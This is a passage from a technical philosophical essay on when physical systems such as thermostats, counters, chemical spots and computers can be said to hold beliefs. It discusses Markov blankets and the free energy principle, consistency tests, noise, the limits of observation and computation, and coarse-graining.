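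3. Assume that the blanket screens the inside from the outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside from the inside. In symbols, p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket). This is the Markov blanket condition.
4. For each blanket state there is an average internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over external states. Pair them, and read the distribution as the belief that the average internal state stands for.
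5. Show that the internal and active states change, on average, in the direction that lowers surprisal. Variational free energy is surprisal plus a measure of the gap between the attributed belief and the actual distribution of external states given the blanket. It is therefore never less than surprisal, and if the gap stays constant, lowering one lowers the other.

For example, suppose a house's outer wall is the blanket. When the wall is cool, it is cold outside 80 per cent of the time and the air inside averages 17 degrees. When the wall is warm, it is cold outside 20 per cent of the time and the air inside averages 21 degrees. An average of 17 degrees inside then stands for a belief of 0.8 that it is cold outside, and an average of 21 degrees stands for a belief of 0.2. In this exact form of the argument, the beliefs match the surroundings by construction, because their values are taken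 from real frequencies. Friston and colleagues also allow an approximate form, in which the observer chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the match may be imperfect.

### What the critics found

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the version that Friston published in 2013. They found that the literature used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, neither of which implies the other. The first is that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. The second is the screening condition in step 3, which is about probabilities.

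One published counterexample has four quantities: one external, one sensory, one active and one internal. Each returns towards zero at rate 1, and each influences every other with strength −2/3, except where the influence condition forbids it. The inside and outside therefore never affect each other directly. But they do affect each other over time through the sensory and active quantities, which form the blanket, and the current values of those two don't capture all of that past influence. Calculating from the reported figures gives a correlation of about 0.15 between inside and outside when the blanket's state is known, whereas screening would require zero.

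In the 2013 version, the internal state stands for a belief, rather than the average internal state. Biehl and colleagues prove that even if both blanket conditions hold, there may be no assignment of beliefs to internal states that satisfies the required equations. When one exists, the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the actual distribution of external states.

Newer versions avoid these proofs by attaching the belief to the most likely, or average, internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal with its own problem. In the house, the figure of 17 degrees depends only on the wall's temperature. Someone who knew that temperature could work out the belief without looking inside, so it is unclear why the interior, rather than the wall, should count as having it.

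Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but that none overturned the principle. They said the principle was meant to apply only where both blanket conditions hold, and that early papers had not made this explicit. They also accepted that the Bayesian interpretation "emerges only in expectation" (on average), and compared this to how neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus.

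Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold and what can be learned from the averages. They studied the simplest suitable systems, in which all influences are linear and weak. Screening holds approximately if the influences are so weak that the product of any two is negligible. Otherwise, it holds only for special layouts or when terms happen to cancel. The derivation also requires certain circulating flows between the parts to vanish, which happens only if the parts influence each other symmetrically. Organisms typically don't affect their surroundings in the same way as their surroundings affect them.

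Their objection to averages is more serious, because it would apply even in a system that met all the other conditions. The principle describes the average rate of change over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, which can differ greatly from how the system actually moves. Suppose that y changes at rate −y + 3b and b changes at rate −b − y, with equal random noise added to both. Without the noise, the pair spirals in to zero. In the steady state, y averages 1/3 when b is 1, so the average rate of change of y is −1/3 + 3, or about 2.67. This average flow alone would suggest that y moves away from zero and keeps growing. Aguilera and colleagues give a similar two-variable example, in which the average flow leads away from a point that attracts the real system.

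In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that these derivations were largely correct and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but he denied that this was fatal. He conjectured that a version about whole paths through time, rather than the probabilities of momentary states, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

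### Spots with no thin blanket

By 2026 the argument had moved on to tests in particular systems. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) simulated two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that feed on one of the chemicals, grow, divide and die. The spots seem good candidates for having Markov blankets because they are compact, exchange material with their surroundings and interact only at short range.

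Pearson measured the average concentration in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, and asked how much one reveals about the other. Over 96,315 observations of spots, the two shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the boundary were a blanket, knowing its state should bring this close to zero. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary reduced it only to 0.061, and knowing the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so with the flow known, each side reveals more about the other.

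A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius screened the core from what lay beyond, but similar bands also screened empty patches of the same size. The screening therefore comes from diffusion and is not evidence that the spots infer anything.

Pearson also constructed a free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as the original hypothesis predicted. A simple measure of how much a spot's shape differed from the typical shape followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The chemical equations contain none of the quantities in the free energy, so an observer can calculate it whether or not the spots perform inference. These results are good evidence against treating a free energy that changes as predicted as a sign of belief. They are weaker evidence against the principle as a whole, because Pearson used coarse summaries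 of the spots' inside and outside and a simulation without the random disturbances that Friston assumes.

The two sides agree that not every boundary is a blanket. Friston and colleagues hold that the inference appears on average, but Aguilera and colleagues answer that the average flow can point towards lower free energy without the system moving that way, even on average. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, a 2026 engineering paper, lists the steady state and the blanket as conditions and introduces beliefs only under "an additional variational interpretation". Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to find out what Friston's argument needs without its approximations. Their regulating set plays a role similar to the steady state's, but they don't know whether the two theories are precisely related.

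### Scrambling the connection

A steady state can contain correlations between a system and its environment that make no difference to the system. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics*, try to pick out the ones that matter by counting information about the environment as semantic, or meaningful, only if it helps the system to go on existing. To test this, they imagine destroying the correlations while leaving the system and the environment otherwise unchanged, then letting both evolve under their usual dynamics. The resulting loss of viability measures how much the information helped the system to go on existing.

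Suppose that food lies to an animal's left or right with equal chances, and that its memory of the place is correct 90 per cent of the time. The animal goes where it remembers the food to be and survives only if it finds it, so its chance of survival is 0.9. If we scramble the connection, so that the animal still remembers "left" half the time but its memory has nothing to do with where the food is, the chance of survival falls to 0.5. The original memory carried about 0.53 bits of information about the food's location, and losing that information lowered the chance of survival by 0.4. If the animal also remembers which way the wind blew yesterday, and scrambling that memory alone doesn't change its chance of survival, then the information in that memory has no meaning in this sense.

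(Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how narrowly the system's own states are concentrated at a later time, because a dead animal decays into a vast number of possible states. Survival is a simpler substitute.)

They then look for the least information that would preserve the system's viability, and read the content of each state from the correlations that remain. The memory "left" means that the food is on the left with probability 0.9. This account allows for some error, since the animal can still be wrong one time in ten, but it handles systematic error less well. If someone moves the animal to a place where its memory is wrong nine times out of ten, the memory "left" is now correlated with food on the right. Judged by correlations, the animal has good information and acts against it, whereas judged by its dynamics and a desire for food, it has a false belief and acts on it sensibly.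 Most people would probably prefer the second description, which is a point in favour of allowing attributed beliefs that don't match the surroundings.

On the other hand, scrambling correctly rules out the doorstop, which has no semantic information because it survives just as well whatever its relation to the door. But it also rules out an ordinary thermostat, which goes on existing whether or not the room is warm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert fix the goal as the system's own continued existence, whereas the good set can contain any goal an observer chooses.

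### What the observer now has to know

All the theories that bring in the environment ask for knowledge that the consistency test does without:

| Approach | What the observer must know |
|---|---|
| Consistency test | How the system's own states change |
| Good regulator theorem | How system and environment respond to each other within the regulating set |
| Internal model principle | How controller, plant and disturbances develop together from every starting point |
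| Free energy principle | The long-run probabilities of their joint states, and the average direction of change |
| Semantic information | Their present correlations, and how both would develop if someone destroyed these |

Applying the free energy principle can require knowing a great deal about a system's dynamics. Pearson notes that the steady state of the simulated chemicals is a function of about two million variables. No one could tabulate it, so the test used averages over a core and a ring.

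Applying the good regulator theorem can require little knowledge of a system's dynamics. To confirm that the thermostat's beliefs are "it is 2" and "it is 3", an observer needs only the two rows of the table of joint states that show what follows from (on, 2) and (off, 3). Both states occur constantly in normal operation, so the observer could learn what follows from them by watching. Scrambling the same thermostat and room would also produce (on, 3) and (off, 2), which never occur while the regulation works. To find out what follows from those, the observer would have to intervene or already know the rules.

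## How exactly must the system's dynamics be known?

To apply the consistency test to a thermostat, an observer must measure how it changes state, and no such measurement is perfect. Some of the measured values can be badly wrong without affecting the test, but others must be exact because an error of one part in a billion can reverse the result.

### Only the zeros count

In the full form of the consistency equation, which Virgo and colleagues give for discrete machines, the transition probability appears on both sides:

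P(h′, s | y) × γ(y′ | y, s) = P(s | y) × γ(y′ | y, s) × ψ(h′ | y′).

If γ(y′ | y, s) is positive, it cancels from both sides of the equation. If it is zero, both sides are zero and the equation holds whatever the beliefs are. So we only need to know whether the machine can pass from y to y′ on input s.

For a thermostat with two states and two inputs, this leaves the observer with eight yes-or-no questions. Estimating a probability as 0.3 when it is really 0.6 doesn't change the result, but mistaking a probability of one in a billion for zero can change it from a fail to a pass.

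The extreme case is the finite machine discussed earlier, in which every transition has positive probability. If s is a subjectively possible input in state y, then ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y) must hold for every state y′. The right-hand side does not depend on y′, so such a machine has only trivial interpretations.

The three-state machine from earlier shows the effect. It had one uncertain state, one state sure of h1 and one sure of h2, under a model in which the input reveals the true hypothesis. With noise added, every input leads from each state to every state with probability at least ε. If ε is 0.001, the machine might move from the uncertain state to "sure of h1" on input s1 with probability 0.998, and to each of the other two states with probability 0.001.

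The uncertain state gives s1 a probability of 0.5, and the posterior after s1 is certainty in h1. Since the machine might be in any of its three states after s1, all three must represent certainty in h1, even the one meant to represent uncertainty. Under this model, only two interpretations are possible, because every state must represent certainty in the same hypothesis, either h1 or h2.

The result is the same if ε is a trillionth. The original interpretation fits only when ε is exactly zero, so it does not become gradually worse as the noise increases.

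A smaller fault does less damage to the interpretation. Suppose the machine's only fault is that it sometimes misses s1 in the uncertain state and stays there. We can then no longer interpret that state as uncertain, only as sure of h1 or sure of h2, but the other two states can keep their old meanings. If the faulty state is sure of h1, it treats s2 as impossible, so the interpretation still allows it to move to "sure of h2" on that input. Either choice gives an interpretation with two different beliefs, though an odd one, because the machine changes its belief only when it receives an input it had ruled out.

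### Noise that does no harm

Random movement among states that carry the same belief never invalidates an interpretation. Suppose the difference counter has a light on its case that flickers at random. The full state consists of the count and whether the light is on, so each input can lead to two next states, one lit and one dark. If the interpretation map ignores the light, both states carry the same belief, and the counter still passes. The observer doesn't need to know how often the light flickers.

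The atoms in a thermostat's metal strip constantly jostle one another, but this doesn't matter as long as it never opens or closes the contact. Biehl and Virgo point out that an interpretation map can assign one belief to many states, so the interpretation already includes a coarser description of the system.

Engineers use the same idea to protect computer memory. If a computer stores each bit three times and reads the majority value, a single flipped copy changes the physical state but not what the state represents. Suppose each copy flips independently with a probability of one in a million at each step. Two or more of the three then flip in the same step about three times in a trillion steps. With five copies, the majority flips about once in 10¹⁷ steps, so extra copies make errors rarer but don't rule them out.

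The exact test is therefore a problem for real computers. If each bit in an unprotected 64-bit register again flips independently with a probability of one in a million per step, the probability that all 64 flip in one step is 10⁻³⁸⁴, which is tiny but still positive. Any pattern of bits can then turn into any other, so only trivial interpretations remain, whatever program the computer runs. Biehl and Virgo chose Moore machines partly because they can represent digital computers, but they represent the computer as designed, in which bits never flip by themselves.

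In Dennett's terms, this moves the consistency test closer to the design stance, because the zeros the test relies on usually describe how a device behaves when it works as intended. An observer who includes every rare fault that physics allows may find hardly any zeros.

### What observations can show

Measurement can show that a transition is possible, since seeing it once is enough. Showing that it is impossible is much harder.

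Suppose an observer puts a machine in the same state n times, gives it the same input each time, and never sees a particular transition. If its true probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without the transition, the observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below about 0.003. After a million trials, the bound is about 0.000003. No finite number of trials brings it to zero.

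The noiseless three-state machine requires eight transition probabilities to be zero. In the uncertain state, each of the two inputs must lead to one particular state, and so must the expected input in each of the two sure states. Each of these four cases forbids two transitions, which the observer can count together as one kind of slip. To be 95 per cent confident of all four bounds together, the observer should use about 4.4/n for each instead of 3/n.

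Data can therefore refute an interpretation but can't prove it. The same is true of any law that says something never happens, and scientists accept many such laws. Suppose an observer starts out with an even chance that the probability of a transition is exactly zero, and otherwise considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 1,000 trials without the transition, the observer will put the chance of exactly zero at 1001/1002, or about 99.9 per cent. But if the alternative is that the transition happens once in a billion trials, the chance stays at almost exactly one half. Confidence that the probability is zero depends heavily on what the observer already believed about how the device works, and for most physical devices a rare fault is the more plausible alternative.

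### Boundaries, hidden states and untested inputs

The observer also has to decide where the system ends. Biehl and Virgo assume that someone has already picked out the candidate system from the rest of the universe, and they cite other research on how to define individuals and boundaries. The choice of boundary can determine whether an interpretation works. Suppose a faulty wire in front of the difference counter drops one signal in a hundred. If the boundary runs between the wire and the counter, the counter is exact and the two-source interpretation still works. If the wire is part of the system, a +1 sometimes leaves the state unchanged. Two neighbouring counts must then represent the same belief, so the two-source interpretation fails.

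The observer could even keep the original interpretation of the computer with flipping bits by treating each flip as an input instead of as randomness inside the machine. The ordinary input and the flips together then determine the computer's next state. The observer can attribute to the computer a model in which flips never happen, which makes them subjectively impossible inputs. The original interpretation satisfies the equation because the equation doesn't constrain what follows such inputs.

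This rescue is too easy, though, because it works equally well for the thermostat contact that sticks one time in ten. The observer only has to treat sticking as an input and interpret the thermostat as certain that it will never stick. An observer can treat any randomness in a finite machine as an input in this way. For the test to exclude anything, the observer needs an independent reason to count something as an input, perhaps that it arrives through a sensor.

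The machine's state must also include everything inside it that affects what happens next. Suppose a contact closes in cool air only when the strip has already started to bend. An observer who records the contact but not the strip will think the contact sticks at random and reject the interpretation. Adding the strip's position to the state may remove the randomness. Incomplete knowledge of the state can thus lead an observer to reject a system that qualifies. Too few trials can cause the opposite error, accepting a system that does not qualify.

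Virgo and colleagues also assume that the same transition probabilities apply at every step. A thermostat whose strip weakens over the years doesn't satisfy this assumption unless its state includes the strip's age or wear. The assumption also matters for the 3/n bound, because the probabilities might change over the course of trials spread over ten years.

Finally, the equation applies even to inputs that the system never receives. Suppose a difference counter has only ever received +1 and, unknown to the observer, would jam on −1, leaving its state unchanged. The two-source interpretation gives −1 a positive probability in every state, so the jam rules out that interpretation. The observer can't discover this from records of the counter's normal operation and has to test it by sending a −1.

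Testing every input in every state is impractical even for small machines. A 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, so trying both inputs once in each state would take more than a thousand years at a billion trials a second. In practice, the observer tests some states and relies on a theory of the mechanism for the others.

### Two problems of computation

Some questions about a system's dynamics would be hard to answer even with unlimited data. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, imagine an experimenter with the best possible data about a physical system, namely complete "snapshots" that give the probability of each state after a fixed time, for every starting state. The task is to find the law that operates continuously between snapshots. For a classical system with finitely many states, the law is a table of the rates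 at which the system jumps from each state to every other.

Cubitt and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, and most experts believe that no such method exists. The difficulty is like that of reading a clock from occasional photographs, which show where a hand is but not how many full turns it has made since the last photograph. A snapshot of the system leaves a set of whole numbers undetermined, and the experimenter must find a combination for which no rate is negative. Cubitt and colleagues encode a standard logic puzzle in this choice, so that finding a valid law would solve the puzzle. The result allows for measurement error and holds for both quantum and classical systems. They also give a method that works for systems with only a few degrees of freedom.

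This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recover the underlying law by collecting enough data. It doesn't directly obstruct the consistency test, because the test works in discrete steps and needs only the zeros of the one-step snapshot for each input.

However, the classical systems that Cubitt and colleagues describe can at best pass the test trivially. Suppose the input sets the jump rates during each step. Since the rates are finite, there is always some chance that no jump happens before the step ends. The machine's present state is then always one of its possible next states, so the posterior after any subjectively possible input must equal the present belief, even though the machine might have different beliefs in different states. Exact Bayesian learning requires the state to change with certainty within the step, which a system that jumps at random moments can't guarantee.

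Checking the beliefs of a finite machine is easy when the interpretation map and model are given. The three-state machine has at most 36 equations to check, one for each combination of present state, input, next state and hypothesis. Checking that the outputs are optimal is harder, because the observer has to compare each output with actions that the machine never takes, and those actions may lead to beliefs that none of its states represent.

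*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a POMDP with an infinite future has a policy that reaches a given level of performance. Any program that attempts this will sometimes fail to give a correct answer, however long it runs. The result holds for both discounted rewards, which Biehl and Virgo use, and undiscounted ones.

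Discounting does make approximation possible. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that rewards collected after n steps count for less as n grows, so a computer can ignore the distant future and still approximate the true value to any desired accuracy. In the corrected version of Sondik's problem, action 1 had a total value of 19.01 at a belief of 0.05 and action 2 had 18.58. The discount factor was 0.9 and no payoff was larger than 4, so everything after the first 51 steps can change either total by less than 0.2. Looking 51 steps ahead is therefore enough to show that action 1 is better.

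At the belief where Sondik's machine switches actions, the two totals are equal. Better approximations bring the computed values closer together, but no finite calculation of this kind shows whether the totals are equal or differ by a tiny amount. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for problems in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. If the best expected discounted reward is above a threshold, a computer will eventually confirm it, but if it isn't, the computation may never end. So an observer can often show that a machine's output is worse than another action, but can't always show that it is optimal.

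Goals without discounting, such as maximising the chance of ever reaching some target, are harder still. Fijalkow and colleagues credit Madani and colleagues with showing that no algorithm can approximate the maximum chance for every POMDP, even to within one third. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that approximation is possible if the present hidden state, the action and the input always determine the next hidden state. A draughty room that never changes meets this condition, but one that might switch between cold and warm at each step doesn't, because cool air could come from either state.

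### Allowing small errors

The obvious remedy is to require only that the new belief be close to the posterior. Virgo and colleagues expected approximate filtering to have its own consistency equation, perhaps based on free energy, but they did not write one down. Relaxing the test also requires a definition of "close", and different definitions give different results.

We can compare the noisy three-state machine with a program that runs Sondik's machine and rounds its state to three decimal places. The error in a single step is the difference between the probability that the new state stands for and the probability Bayes' rule requires.

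| | Rounded program | Noisy three-state machine (ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in one step | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Average error in one step | At most 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

The three-state machine's average error comes from a 0.001 chance of an error of 0.5 and a 0.001 chance of an error of 1. Both machines meet a limit of 0.01 on the average error, but only the rounded program meets the same limit on the largest error. An average suits rare faults better because it shrinks smoothly as they become rarer. However, the observer then has to estimate the transition probabilities, because their size matters again.

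Small errors in single steps can also build up. Suppose the difference counter misses one input in a thousand, and that +1s and −1s arrive equally often. The average error in a step is never more than 0.00025, which is smaller than the three-state machine's. But after 10,000 inputs the counter has missed about ten, and its count is typically off by about three, so its odds are wrong by a factor of 27. Nothing in the mechanism will correct them. If the hidden fact can change, old mistakes matter less. In the room with a 10 per cent chance of switching, each possible switch reduces the difference between two beliefs by 20 per cent before the next reading arrives.

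A tolerance alone also allows too many interpretations. We can attribute to any machine a model in which the inputs carry no evidence, and assign its states slightly different beliefs, such as 0.5001 and 0.4999. The correct posterior then always equals the prior, and the machine's error never exceeds 0.0002. This interpretation isn't trivial in the strict sense, but it is just as uninformative. A useful tolerance would have to be set relative to how much the evidence changes the beliefs. For the three-state machine, an average error of 0.0015 is small compared with the change of 0.5 that the first input should produce.

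The 2025 theorem about good regulators relaxes the test in another way, by allowing an agent to forget. The three-state machine could then miss the evidence in s1 and stay uncertain, because "h1 or h2" is still true if h1 is. But it would fail the test if a flipped bit could make it "sure of h2" after receiving s1, however rarely.

### Approximate information states

Control theorists have a precise theory of approximation that might help. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the agent's full history of observations and actions, and ask when a shorter summary would do nearly as well. They define an approximate information state as a summary that meets two conditions at every step, for every history and every action:

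- The expected reward predicted from the summary is within ε of the expected reward given the full history.
- The probabilities that the summary gives for its own next value are within a distance δ of the correct ones.

Here ε is an error in reward, not the noise in the three-state machine. If both errors are zero, a policy based on the summary can be exactly optimal. If not, a policy that is optimal for the summary may lose some reward, and Subramanian and colleagues prove a limit on that loss. The limit is twice a sum in which each remaining step adds ε and each prediction of the next summary adds δ times a measure of how much the future value depends on the summary.

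Suppose an agent has ten steps left, each reward is between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. If we measure δ by adding up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, the multiplier is at most half the number of steps that follow. The total is then at most

10 × 0.01 + 0.001 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) / 2 = 0.1225,

and the agent loses at most 0.245 out of a possible 10. For an infinite future with discount factor β and rewards no larger than r, *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding limit on the error in value as ε/(1 − β) + 2βδr/(1 − β)². With the same ε and δ, a discount factor of 0.9 and r equal to 1, this comes to 0.28.

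This theory explains how errors add up, and an observer could apply it to the rounded version of Sondik's program by treating the attributed POMDP as the environment. But it doesn't yet define approximate belief, because an information state only has to be good enough for choosing actions. It doesn't have to stand for any particular belief. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, an agent maintains a machine and remembers only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. This pair is an exact information state however fast the machine wears out. After ten days, though, the same pair would stand for a strong belief that the machine is worn if wear is fast, and a weak one if wear is slow.

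The theory also assumes that the summary is a fixed function of the history. This doesn't hold for the state of the noisy three-state machine, because two copies with the same history can end up in different states. An observer would have to extend the definition to cover random faults. A related definition, in *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), compares the set of outcomes possible given the history with the set possible given the summary, ignoring their probabilities. A rare outcome then counts as much as a common one, so the problem with the zeros would return.

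For rare faults, a simpler approach is to keep the exact interpretation but limit how long it has to hold. Suppose an observer tests each of the four relevant combinations of state and input in the three-state machine a million times and sees no slip. The observer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a slip is below 0.0000044 at each step, and therefore that the chance of any slip in the next 1,000 steps is below 0.5 per cent. The observer can then say that the machine will very probably update exactly as Bayes' rule requires over that period. Finite data can support this claim, unlike the claim that slips are impossible.

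The observer must still decide which states and inputs to include. If only those that occur in normal operation count, the counter that jams on −1 passes as long as it receives only +1s. Putnam's argument about the rock would also succeed, because it matches the rock to an automaton only over a single run. To exclude such cases, the observer has to include states and inputs that may never occur, and either test them deliberately or trust a theory of how the system would respond.

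## Can a coarser description stand in for the microscopic one?

The definition of a consistent interpretation doesn't require testing a thermostat atom by atom, which nobody could do. The observer may choose how finely to divide the thermostat's states, and may assign the same belief to many of them. Even an observer who started from the atoms could assign a belief of 0.8 that the room is cold to every arrangement in which the contact is closed, and 0.2 to every arrangement in which it is open. This interpretation map sorts an enormous number of physical states into two groups. Random movement within a group doesn't make the interpretation inconsistent, as with the counter's flickering light.

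The map is therefore already a coarse-graining, a description in which each state stands for many finer ones. An observer usually knows how the contact behaves but nothing about the atoms, and so needs to know whether an interpretation that fits the coarse description also fits the underlying physics.

### Passing an interpretation down

The difference counter, whose state is k = i − j, is coarser than the two-count machine, whose state is (i, j). Virgo and colleagues explain why the two-count machine inherits every interpretation of the difference counter.

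Suppose the finer machine is in state (3, 1) and receives −1. An observer can find the new difference by letting the machine move to (3, 2) and then subtracting, which gives 1. The observer can also subtract first, which gives 2, and then let the difference counter go down by one, which again gives 1. The two methods agree for every state and both inputs, because (i + 1) − j = (i − j) + 1 and i − (j + 1) = (i − j) − 1.

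Whenever the routes agree in this way, any interpretation of the coarse machine gives one for the fine machine. The observer assigns to (i, j) whatever belief the difference counter has at i − j:

| | Before | After an input of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-count machine | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Difference counter | 2 | 1 |
| Belief in the first source | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The beliefs in the bottom row belong to the difference counter, so they already follow Bayes' rule. The two-count machine moves between states that carry the same beliefs, so its transitions follow the rule too. Virgo and colleagues say the interpretation has been "pulled back" from one machine to the other, and they left the general theory for later. The argument also covers random transitions in machines with separate, countable states, as long as every possible move of the fine machine corresponds to a possible move of the coarse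 one.

An interpretation of the fine machine may not carry over to the coarse one. When an observer interprets the two-count machine as estimating a coin's bias, (2, 2) and (10, 10) stand for beliefs held with different confidence. Both states have a difference of 0, so the difference counter can't represent both beliefs. An observer who knows only the coarse machine will miss interpretations like this one, but every interpretation they find will also fit the fine machine.

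### When a coarse description runs on its own

A coarse description runs on its own if the present group and the input fix the probability of each next group, whichever state in the present group the system is really in. Mathematicians call such a grouping strongly lumpable. Here are three coarse descriptions of the two-count machine:

| What the observer records | Does it run on its own? | What happens on −1 |
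|---|---|---|
| The difference, i − j | Yes | Goes down by one |
| The total, i + j | Yes | Goes up by one |
| Whether i − j is positive, zero or negative | No | From "positive", may stay or become "zero" |

The third description fails because it omits information needed to predict the next state. The states (2, 1) and (3, 1) are both "positive", but −1 takes the first to (2, 2), which is "zero", and the second to (3, 2), which is still "positive". An observer who records only the sign will think the machine sometimes responds to −1 and sometimes ignores it. How often it seems to respond will also depend on earlier inputs, since a machine that has just received a hundred +1s won't reach zero for a long time.

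This makes the natural interpretation of the sign inconsistent. Suppose "positive" stands for a belief of 0.75 in the first source and "zero" for 0.5. Since −1 can lead from "positive" to either "positive" or "zero", both would have to stand for the same posterior.

One interpretation still works, however. In its model, the first source always gives +1 and the second always gives −1. "Positive" means certainty that the source is the first one, "negative" means certainty that it is the second, and "zero" means an even chance of either. An input of −1 when the sign is positive is then subjectively impossible, so the interpretation allows any response to it. This interpretation also fits the two-count machine, even though the current sign and the input don't always determine the next sign. To test an interpretation's beliefs, an observer needs only a complete list of the possible moves between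 groups, though predicting the next group also requires the probabilities of those moves.

The total has the opposite defect. Its next value can be predicted from its current value alone, but it goes up by one whatever input arrives, so no belief based on it can respond to evidence.

### Levels that behave like software

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a natural system has a coarse level that runs on its own, as a computer program does. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors.

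Rosas and colleagues compare predicting a coarse level's future from its own history alone with predicting it from the full microscopic history. In each case, they group the histories that lead to the same predictions. If the two sets of groups match one to one, the level is causally closed. If the microscopic history doesn't improve the predictions, the level is informationally closed. They prove that these two conditions are equivalent. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure as control. For example, someone who changes a program's code reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

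A simple model of a gas meets the condition. Forty molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability 0.5. If 30 molecules are on the left, that number falls with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375 and rises with probability 0.5 × 10/40 = 0.125. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 they are. An observer who knows only the number on the left, from 0 to 40, can therefore predict how it will change as accurately as one who knows which of about 1.1 trillion arrangements the molecules are in. If some molecules were less likely to move than others, the observer would also have to know where those were.

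Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure, which holds when the simplest machine that predicts the coarse level is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that predicts the fine level. Causal closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

A system may have several closed levels. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network whose points form communities. Someone can follow only which community the walker is in or, more coarsely, only the size of that community. The coarsest description always has a single state, and it is closed because that state never changes. Closure alone therefore isn't enough to determine the right level, just as consistency isn't enough to exclude a trivial interpretation.

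Closure does not remove the need to know about the microscopic level. Once the observer knows that the coarse description is closed, it can replace the fine one, but a record of the coarse level may not reveal differences between microscopic states in the same group. Rosas and colleagues warn that their causal conclusions hold under intervention only if the observer sees the whole microscopic system, and are otherwise a best guess. The makers of a digital chip can rely on small voltage differences not mattering because they designed it that way, but anyone studying a brain has to establish something similar by experiment.

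### Martians who need no coarse description

Some observers might have no use for coarse descriptions. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as an objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They could predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing prices on Wall Street, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They would not need to attribute beliefs to people to predict them, just as engineers do not need to attribute beliefs to thermostats. If having beliefs means being predictable only from the intentional stance, then people have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

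Dennett replied that such physicists would miss real patterns, and gave the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Suppose the Martians predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords as he places the order. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed the pattern. In coarse-graining terms, "ordering 500 shares" is a group of physical events, and what the market does next hardly depends on which of them occurs.

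He also imagined a contest in which the Martian and a human observer predict what will happen after a woman answers the telephone. The human hears her say that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and hears her ask the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details like how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. To a Martian with no notion of belief, the human's success would look like magic.

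McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that the same Martian would be equally baffled by a prediction about a rock. A person who sees a slope with nothing to stop the rock will predict that it crosses a line painted halfway down, whereas the Martian must calculate every bounce. Nobody concludes from this that the rock has beliefs, so the contest shows that coarse descriptions can be powerful, but not when they should mention beliefs.

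*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes that an account in terms of belief must bring together episodes that a physical or chemical account would leave unrelated. If an animal brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, that rule covers all the episodes, and talk of belief adds nothing. If it gets food in many ways and in response to many kinds of stimulus, the episodes may have nothing in common except that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Bennett suggests that thermostats fail this condition. Whether an animal meets it depends on how varied its behaviour is, however good the Martians are at physics.

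### Patterns as short descriptions

Ten years after his first reply, Dennett explained more precisely in *Real Patterns* (1991) what the Martians would miss. He used pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Transmitting any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture of alternating bars, each ten dots wide, needs only a short rule. If noise has changed some of the dots, the sender can transmit the rule followed by a list of exceptions.

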